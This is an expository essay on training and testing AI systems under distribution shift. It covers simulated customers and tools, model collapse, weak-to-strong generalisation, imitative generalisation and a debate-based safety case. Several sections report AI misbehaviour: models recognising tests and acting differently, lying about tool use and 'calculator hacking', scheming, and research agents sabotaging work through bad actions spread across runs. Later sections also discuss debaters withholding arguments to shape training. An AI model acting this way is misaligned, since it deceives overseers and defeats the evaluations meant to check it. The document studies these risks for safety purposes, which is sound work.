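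In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used an algorithm to set the ranges during training. Training began with a single simulated environment. Whenever the policy performed well at the edge of the current range for a property, such as the size of the cube, the algorithm widened that range. The policy controlled the fingers, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. OpenAI reported that the real hand solved the cube 60% of the time, but only 20% from the hardest scrambles. These figures came from only ten trials.

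The coverage bound can't explain why this worked so well. Suppose real friction is spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.65, and the simulator draws it evenly from 0.2 to 1.0. The simulator's range is eight times as wide, so $w = 8$. With ten independent properties like this, $w = 8^{10}$, or about a billion, and the bound is useless. Domain randomisation probably works mostly because a policy that has to succeed under many conditions can't rely on the details of any one of them. OpenAI's policy also had a memory, and it seemed to use the first few moves to adjust to the hand it was controlling.

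*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes something similar for language models. Developers would generate many scenarios around decisions that seldom come up in ordinary use, varying the irrelevant details. For example, a user might argue that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. Synthetic data may be the only option for such decisions, but nobody has a sample of real ones to compare it with, so developers would be relying on generalisation here too.

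### Simulated customers

The support company can easily vary prices and router models, but simulating the customer is harder. Developers of conversational agents usually give another language model a customer's goal and have it talk to the agent. They use these simulated users in both training and testing, yet *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons between simulated users and people as scarce.

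*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compares simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders by talking to a customer and changing records in a database. Across 165 tasks, 451 people played the customer, with three people per task, and 31 language models played the same roles. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

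The simulated customers were easier to help. They tended to state all the relevant details at once, and they seldom accused the agent of anything when it made a mistake. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with people's.

| Share of customer messages that were or contained | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
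| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Short messages were 29 times as common among people, so $w$ is at least 29 for this simulator. An agent that mishandled every short message would go wrong on 1% of the simulator's messages and 29% of people's. (Zhou and colleagues counted most of these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate.)

A better language model isn't necessarily a better simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into a score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, general ability didn't reliably predict the score. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored no higher. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found and asked it to behave accordingly.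 Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that comparing average success rates can understate the gap between simulated and real customers. They ran τ-bench's shopping tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose 18 tasks, three at each level of success from zero to five successful runs. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, close to the 45.2% it achieved with people in the United States. But at a given level of difficulty, the two rates differed by 15 percentage points on average. With people, the agent succeeded in 31% of conversations about the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in 39% of those about tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

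Part of the first gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row, so some of the tasks that looked impossible were only difficult. This doesn't explain the gap at 60%, though there were only three tasks per level.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Results with real people differed from simulation by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated customers would miss these differences.

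Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. People caused most of the failures in their own conversations, for example by misunderstanding an instruction or doing only part of the task. An agent trained on simulated customers would therefore practise avoiding its own mistakes but get little practice at noticing the customer's.

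Both studies tested agents but didn't train them, so they don't show how much training on simulated customers would hurt. The participants were also paid to play a role, and someone who has lost their own money may be even less patient.

### Simulated tools

An agent that edits files and runs commands also needs an environment to act in. Developers can't test it on live systems, because it could leak data or delete something. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a language model to produce the results that the agent's commands would have returned.

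Researchers started from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. A newer model took over at some point in each record, and GPT-5.4 simulated its tools. To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Then they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, and 50% would mean that the copy judging realism couldn't tell the two apart.

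The result is impressive, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against this type of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still detect differences. The simulator also depends on real records, and the original conversation becomes less useful as the new model's behavior diverges from the old one's.

### Training on a model's own outputs

The company could also train each new assistant on text that the previous one wrote. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024) that repeating this can severely degrade a model. Rare outputs disappear first, because a finite sample often contains none of them, and later models produce an increasingly narrow range. When they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then on its own output for several generations, it eventually responded to a prompt about medieval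 architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

A normal distribution shows how this happens. Start with variance $\sigma_0^2$, draw $n$ samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat. The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the samples, closer to them than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average:

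$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

With $n = 100$, each round loses 1% of the variance in expectation, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%, and the average is higher because a few runs end with a large variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would remove the bias, but a typical run would still fall to about 36% because random errors also accumulate.

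When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, 0.1% of samples lie more than two original standard deviations from the mean, down from 4.6% (ignoring any drift in the mean). The ratio of real to synthetic probability in the coverage bound is about 19 at two original standard deviations and 1,500 at three. The synthetic data therefore loses the unusual questions that an assistant most needs to practise.

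Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their real data. They compared what happens when each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data with what happens when it is added to the earlier data. In linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if developers replace the data. If they keep all of it, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times its value after one round. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same difference.

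The normal distribution behaves in the same way. If each fit uses all the samples so far, the newest 100 are only a fraction $1/k$ of the pool in round $k$, and the expected loss in that round is $1/(100k^2)$ instead of $1/100$. The expected variance after 100 rounds is then

$$\prod_{k=1}^{100}\left(1 - \frac{1}{100k^2}\right) \approx 98\%$$

of the original. Even Shumailov and colleagues had found that their language model deteriorated much less when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

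The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1% synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the model, which is much milder than the model's output degenerating into nonsense. Suppose developers estimate a quantity by averaging measurements with a random error of 1, but 1% of the measurements are synthetic and all of those are 1 too high. The average is then off by 0.01 however many measurements they take. With 100 measurements, the random error of the average is 0.1, which hides this bias. With a million, the random error is 0.001, and the bias accounts for almost all of the remaining error. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions of the term and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on assumptions that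 don't match practice.

A company that keeps its real conversations seems able to avoid runaway collapse, but systematic errors in its synthetic answers will remain. Checking the synthetic data also makes a big difference. AlphaProof learned from its own proofs without collapsing because Lean discarded the invalid ones, so each round added information that the model's raw output didn't contain.

### Synthetic questions and synthetic answers

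"Synthetic data" can mean real questions with answers that a model wrote, or invented questions with a reliable check on the answers. Suppose the assistant disagrees with the answers in its training data 0.1% of the time. If a model wrote those answers and 2% of them are wrong, the assistant can be wrong whenever it disagrees with a correct answer or agrees with an incorrect one. The coverage bound then gives the following limits, ignoring sampling error:

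| Questions | Answers or checks | Highest possible error on real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Correct | 0.1% |
| Real | 2% wrong | 0.1% + 2% = 2.1% |
| Synthetic, with $w = 50$ | Correct | 50 × 0.1% = 5% |
| Synthetic, with $w = 50$ | 2% wrong | 50 × 2.1% = 105%, so no guarantee |

Training on real questions with answers written by another model leaves no shift in the inputs, but the assistant learns the other model's mistakes. If that model still gives the old refund period of 60 days, collecting more customer questions will only produce more wrong answers about refunds, so the company needs a better source of answers.

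Invented questions with correct checks, such as AlphaProof's variants and the bugs that coding models create for themselves to fix, have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out questions that customers ask. Better checking can't supply the missing questions, so the company would have to compare its synthetic questions with customers' real ones and fill the gaps.

Even an automatic check on invented tasks may not measure what the company cares about. τ-bench counts a conversation as successful if the database ends up in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues found that when conversations failed this check, people still considered 71% of them successful. When conversations passed, people considered 33% of them unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people weren't always right, since customers can't see the database. But the check can be wrong too, because some tasks have more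 than one acceptable solution and it accepts only one.

Simulated customers make poor judges too. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed about half the scale higher than people did. Developers who use the same model to play the customer and rate the agent get both kinds of error, as in the last row of the table.

### When a model can recognise a test

Synthetic tasks are often recognizable as synthetic. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

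Developers have reported the same ability in newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published with the model, reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned much more often than earlier models that it was being tested. But a lack of such comments isn't reassuring. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

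A model that can recognise tests can behave differently in them than in real use. If nearly all tests look like tests and nearly all real use looks real, a test score measures behaviour in conversations that look like tests. The model could get the same score with almost any behaviour in conversations that look real. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Training in recognisable simulations may have rewarded different behaviour there, as with the coding model that tried tricks when it detected a fake environment. A model could also misbehave only in settings that its training never covered.

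Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed complete transcripts from GPT-5.2 to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. It flagged as tests 99.99% of transcripts from tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers) and 5.4% of those from real use. So 94.6% of real conversations looked real, compared with about 0.01% of the scheming tests, and $w$ is at least about 9,500. A model that misbehaved whenever a conversation looked real, and only then, would fail about one scheming test in 10,000.

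These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect. The judge often relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`, and it flagged competition mathematics and coding tests almost as reliably. A mathematics test can measure mathematics without looking like ordinary conversation, but a test of honesty or obedience needs to look realistic because its developers want to know what the model does when nobody seems to be testing it.

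A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far. But OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that test awareness had already influenced alignment test results, citing cases involving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and advises readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness alongside the test results.

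### Testing on replayed conversations

Developers who already have a model in use can build tests from real conversations, which OpenAI began to describe publicly in December 2025. The method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call deployment simulation works as follows:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
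3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Other models search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, the researchers count again in real conversations and compare the rates with their forecasts.

Replayed conversations look real because they use real prompts. A judge flagged 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of GPT-5.2's actual conversations.

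In the main test, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table gives five of them.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
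| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Over three releases, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. This is useful for telling rare problems from common ones. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and the rate tripled when it was expected to fall.

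Deployment simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was no lower by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It helped more when rates changed substantially. Of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. Developers care most about such changes, but they don't know beforehand which rates will change.

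OpenAI's usual tests contain difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average use. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell by almost half. Over 13 large changes in harmful content, replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. This slightly overstates replay's advantage, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on prompts about extremism, which no model had failed.

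The researchers also traced the source of the GPT-5.4 errors. They used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had originally produced, which removes any difference in the prompts. Most of the largest errors remained, so these came from differences between the replay set-up and ChatGPT. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that in real use, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

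Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the actual rates, which is surprisingly good for prompts two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. People rarely gave chatbots such tasks in 2023 and 2024, so these larger errors are roughly what the coverage bound predicts.

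Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often another model found something wrong with their replies. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic tests of serious misbehaviour, on 53 of 55 pairs. Synthetic tests may therefore be good enough for ranking models even if they can't predict how often each one will fail. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings may agree because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misbehaviour Petri was designed to find.

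Replayed conversations can only show how a model handles requests that people have already made, so they leave out requests for things that only the new model can do. OpenAI's sample also excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file. A sample can also be too small to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

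## What if people cannot reliably judge the outputs?

OpenAI's replayed conversations reveal only the kinds of misbehaviour that a grading model can recognise. If a reply is wrong but looks fine to every grader, neither replaying more conversations nor training on them will expose the error. When one of the support company's customers has a very rare crash, for example, supervisors can read the assistant's explanation but can't tell whether it is right. The proposal then fails at its first link, because people can't evaluate the outputs, even if the training inputs match deployment perfectly.

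### Careless supervisors and mistaken ones

Suppose routers crash in ten equally common ways, and the assistant has to say whether each type of crash is a hardware or a software fault. Supervisors label 100 recent cases of each type, and training teaches the assistant to give the most common label for that type. Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong.

If the supervisors are merely careless, their errors are random, and about 80 of the 100 labels for each kind of crash are right. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that most labels for a given kind are wrong is at most $e^{-2 \cdot 100 \cdot 0.3^2} = e^{-18}$, or about one in 66 million. The assistant almost certainly learns the right answer for all ten kinds.

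Now suppose the supervisors are careful but misunderstand two of the ten kinds and always label them wrongly. Again, 20% of the labels are wrong, but the assistant learns to get those two kinds wrong every time, and more labels only make it more confident in those wrong answers.

| | Careless supervisors | Mistaken supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20% | 20% |
| Assistant's true error rate | about 0% | 20% |
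| Error rate measured by the same supervisors | about 20% | 0% |

The measured error rates rank the two assistants in the wrong order, so developers who relied on their supervisors' grades would prefer the one that is wrong a fifth of the time.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this contrast in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). For a set of science questions, they trained a simple classifier, the supervisor, on some of the numerical features that a language model computes from each question. A student classifier could use all of the features, so it could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student did not do much better than the supervisor. The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on this set did much better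 than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the supervisor's own labels, training removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so the student ended up close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

### Tasks that nobody can check in time

The support company will eventually find out about some of its supervisors' mistakes. If the assistant blames the software and the updated router still crashes a month later, the customer will send it back. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are concerned with tasks where such a correction may come too late. They call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can write down the exact rule, but people do it reliably. They may make systematic errors on other fuzzy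 tasks, such as working out what an experiment implies about whether a future AI system would scheme against its developers.

Scientists have often misjudged such questions. Physicists widely believed that a "luminiferous aether" carried light waves until experiments and a better theory made them give up the idea. In alignment research, though, an error could be exposed by the release of a dangerous system that everyone had judged safe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do alignment research well the first time, and that training on human approval can't achieve this because approval doesn't show that the work is correct. They see two alternatives for developers, which are to train on a proxy that people can judge and rely on generalisation to the true task, or to improve the judging with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

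In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues set out what training on a proxy has to assume:

1. Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
2. This connection survives the change from training to deployment.
3. Performance on both tasks survives that change too.

They worry less about the last two assumptions, because online learning can help with both. This is convincing for the third assumption, at least on the proxy, where developers can keep scoring and retraining the system. It is less convincing for the second. Suppose an agent learns to predict the results of honesty tests, and this skill helps it design good tests only for models like those it trained on. With newer models, the skill no longer helps it design good tests, but the agent can still predict the results of existing tests very well. Its proxy score stays high, so online learning does not correct the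 problem.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a supervisor that does it badly. They hoped it could, because a large model has already learned a lot from its original training on text. The supervisor might only need to show the model which of its abilities to use, without having those abilities itself.

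They couldn't test this with people supervising superhuman models, so they replaced the people with small models:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show what it could do with perfect supervision.

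Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the large model reaches 75% accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%, because 75% is halfway between 60% and 90%. The models came from the same family as GPT-4, and their training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Some supervisors were only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

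| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best simple remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | With the weakest supervisor and largest student, a "confidence loss" raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Training through a series of intermediate models helped, especially for large students |
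| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels helped, but much of the gap remained |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting, which is encouraging and was not obvious beforehand. But the results were worst on predicting people's preferences, which matters most for this proposal because reward models must predict these preferences.

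The confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer, rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no), so the student can keep its answer when the supervisor disagrees. Suppose the supervisor gives a 60% chance that an answer is correct, and the student gives 10%. If the student's rounded answer has a weight of 0.75, the training target is $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.15$, which is close to the student's original 10%. This helps when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it also reinforces the student's confident errors, much as training on a majority vote does. On some tasks, the method made the results worse.

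Ordinary training can also go on too long. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's errors, even during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, a student that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly would copy the supervisor exactly, and its PGR would be zero.

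How well the student can copy its supervisor therefore matters a great deal. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, perhaps because one model's errors are hard for another to reproduce. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when copying is easy by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's opinion to every question. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may be closer to this test than to the main experiments. The main experiments were also easier because the models had read huge amounts of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks that nobody can do.

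### Training on the easy cases

Supervisors could label only the cases they are sure about, instead of labelling hard cases badly. This avoids wrong labels in training, but the system then has to generalise from easy cases to hard ones. Burns and colleagues describe this shift in inputs as a classic case of covariate shift.

Chess puzzles have a difficulty rating based on how often people solve them. In one experiment, models trained only on the easiest puzzles, rated up to 800, did well on the full set of test puzzles. They also improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than the untrained model, and sometimes slightly worse. This doesn't show in the average accuracy, because most of the improvement came from easy and medium puzzles.

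On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it, provided that all larger models in the same family could too. Large models trained on easy questions often performed well, but adding harder questions generally raised accuracy further, even though every label was correct in both cases. Clymer and colleagues found moderate transfer from easy to hard tasks in reward models. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on easy visual pattern-completion puzzles judged answers to much harder ones correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results support training on easy cases as a starting point, but it would be risky for the support company to assume that an assistant trained on billing questions can diagnose rare crashes.

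### Supervisors who face a shift themselves

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the supervisor had learned from the same kind of data it later labelled. People who judge a new system may not have that advantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who knows one type of scanner and misreads images from another.

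Researchers trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. They then trained a strong model on these labels and tested it on photographs with the same corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong model did worse than its supervisor. The strong model was trained on the target task in the sense that the inputs matched, but its supervisor was less competent on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones. The same thing could happen whenever a company releases a product that its supervisors don't yet understand.

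Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The strong model first trains on examples where they all agree, then on all the examples while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. On tasks with a shift, RAVEN did over 30% better than the best alternative method. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it was never given the correct answers. But it can only choose among the supervisors' answers. If a flashing red light on the new router means a failed update and every supervisor labels it as overheating, RAVEN will use those wrong diagnoses in the first stage of training because the supervisors agree on them.

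### Why Leike doesn't want to rely on generalisation alone

Leike, who led the team that ran the weak-to-strong experiments, argues against taking a "leap of faith" on their method in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. One reason he gives is that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers could no longer check its work. If it had its own goals, it might start acting on them then. Good results on tasks with known answers would therefore be poor evidence of how the model would behave on tasks without them.

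He suggests several ways to combine generalisation with better judging. People could compare outputs with the help of an AI assistant, and developers could train a strong model on those comparisons to serve as a reward model. People could also judge a limited number of debates between AI systems, and a strong model could generalise their verdicts to new debates. Or developers could train a system with scalable oversight and use a separately trained reward model only as a check on it. Each added check makes lying harder, because a dishonest model has to keep its answers consistent across all of them.

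Most of these combinations need a reward model trained from weak supervision. Leike notes that his team had not studied how well such a model withstands optimisation, which is a large gap in the plan.

His optimism rests partly on people being better at judging work than at doing it. He reports that the InstructGPT workers' ability to judge replies corresponded to a model trained with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the model corresponding to their ability to write them. Those replies were to everyday requests, and the advantage may be much smaller for safety research.

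### Producing labels for the new questions

Christiano proposed a different approach in *Learning the prior* (2020). Suppose developers have a set $D$ of past questions with known answers and a set $D^*$ of new questions whose answers are unknown, such as forecasts about the coming years. Developers would usually train a network on $D$ and apply it to $D^*$. How the network generalises then depends on incidental details of the training method, such as which solution gradient descent finds first.

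If both sets were small, developers could avoid this by hiring a person to study $D$ and then answer every question in $D^*$. If only $D^*$ were large, the person could answer a random sample of it, and a network trained on those answers could predict the person's answers to the rest. The network would then train on target questions, and the person would generalise from the old questions to the new ones.

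In practice $D$ is also far too large for anyone to read. Christiano's idea is to have a machine search for a text $z$ that tells people what they would have learned from $D$. A good $z$ should seem plausible to people before they see the data, and it should help them predict the known answers. Writing $P_H$ for a person's probabilities, the search looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

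People then read $z^*$ and label a sample of $D^*$, and a network learns from those labels. In astronomy, $D$ might be the recorded movements of the planets and $z^*$ the laws of physics.

Suppose every crash in the support company's old tickets involved a router that was both overheated and bought in July. The notes "overheating causes crashes" and "routers bought in July crash" predict the old tickets equally well, and a network could learn either rule. People find the first note much more plausible, so the $P_H(z)$ term selects it, and they will use it to label the new router's crashes. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which explains a simplified version of the method, says, "We supervise how the model does the transfer".

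The difficulty is finding a good enough $z$. A network stores what it learned from $D$ in billions of weights. For people using $z$ to do as well as the network, $z$ has to contain about as much information in a form they can use. In replies to readers, Christiano said this seemed really hard, that $z$ might have to look a lot like the network's weights, and that the proposal might partly restate the original problem. He had first hoped that AI assistance would let people use an enormous $z$, but later became less optimistic about that. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

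Even if this approach worked, it would produce only the answers that well-informed people would give. If people hold a false belief that makes a bad $z$ seem plausible, their labels will be wrong too. The approach would also guarantee only good average behaviour. Christiano acknowledged this when a reader described a network that gives a disastrous answer so rarely that it probably never does so in training.

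### Debate as a way to improve the judging

Scalable oversight keeps the true task and tries to improve the judge. In debate, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who is right. Suppose an agent's conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels, ending in 10,000 basic claims. That is too many for a person to check. But if the conclusion is wrong because one basic claim is false, the critic can trace the error down through one claim at each level, and the judge has to check only the basic claim at the end. An honest critic can win this way against any false answer whose flaw it can find.

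*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company could use debate to argue that a particular system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The paper considers a slightly superhuman system that does research inside an AI company, and focuses mainly on the danger that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

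The company uses two copies of the system. One copy, the oracle, discusses research ideas with staff but can't run code. The other is an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a research question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take people one or two weeks. It returns a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. Staff don't ask the agent questions that depend on value judgements, because people are more likely to have systematic biases about those.

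The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, so that neither side could do much better with a different strategy.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't rise above a slightly larger limit $\varepsilon$.
4. A system with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

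Online training supports the third claim. The developers run a debate on every answer from the oracle and every action by the agent, with a question such as "is this the right next action?" and the same rewards as in the original training. They update the system after every $k$ steps. Suppose the system becomes less accurate on a new research topic, or starts to behave differently because it detects that it is deployed. False answers will then earn a lower reward in the debates on the new outputs, and the next update will bring the error rate back down.

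This is Christiano's low-stakes argument with debate as an imperfect evaluator. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a term $\rho\varepsilon' T$ to his bound to account for the errors that debate misses. Here $\rho$ is again the maximum loss from one decision, and $T$ is the number of decisions.

For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error is a deliberate step towards sabotage. They then argue that sabotage takes at least $Z$ bad actions in a single run and that the agent can't take that many. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5% and $Z$ is 20. The expected number of bad actions is five, and if errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about three in ten million.

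But deliberate sabotage wouldn't consist of independent errors. An agent that takes 20 bad actions in every fourth run and none in the others also has an error rate of 0.5%, and its sabotage succeeds a quarter of the time. Buhl and colleagues recognise part of this problem, saying that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate and that copies of one system might do this without exchanging messages. The company therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, which is more demanding than a limit on the average.

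The company also tests each finished paper more thoroughly, by training a checker on it and holding $n$ debates. It uses the paper only if the paper wins all of them. If a false paper has an independent 30% chance of winning each of five debates, it passes 0.24% of the time. But if it wins by exploiting a bias that all the judgements share, it passes every time.

### What the safety case still needs

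Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. One gap is assurance that the system explores fully in training. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the system tries. If a debater never uses its most effective objections, perhaps to keep training from strengthening them, its score could stop rising while it is still far from its best. Developers would then wrongly conclude that the first claim holds. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for example, fixing one debater and training the other against it to see whether better attacks exist. KataGo's developers learned about its weakness in much the same way. But Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

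The safety case also depends on sound human input. People could not judge nearly all of the debates, so a model that imitates human judges would decide them. The human judges' systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating them both have to stay small. To measure the judges' errors, developers could hold trial debates in mathematics, where they know the answers. However, people who judge mathematics well may still misjudge research. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

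The third requirement is stability. A debater can sometimes win with an argument that contains a flaw neither side can find in any reasonable time. The researchers hope to prevent this with a version of debate in which one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is. This works only if small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. If an answer depends on 20 independent claims that are each 99% likely, it is 82% likely to be right. If each is 96% likely, the figure falls to 44%. In unstable cases the system gives no answer, which is safe, but the method is useless if many research questions are unstable.

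Finally, the argument works only in low-stakes settings. If a few bad actions can cause a disaster, the third and fourth claims fail, because retraining comes too late and even a small error rate allows too much harm. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for extending the case to high-stakes settings but aren't confident in them.

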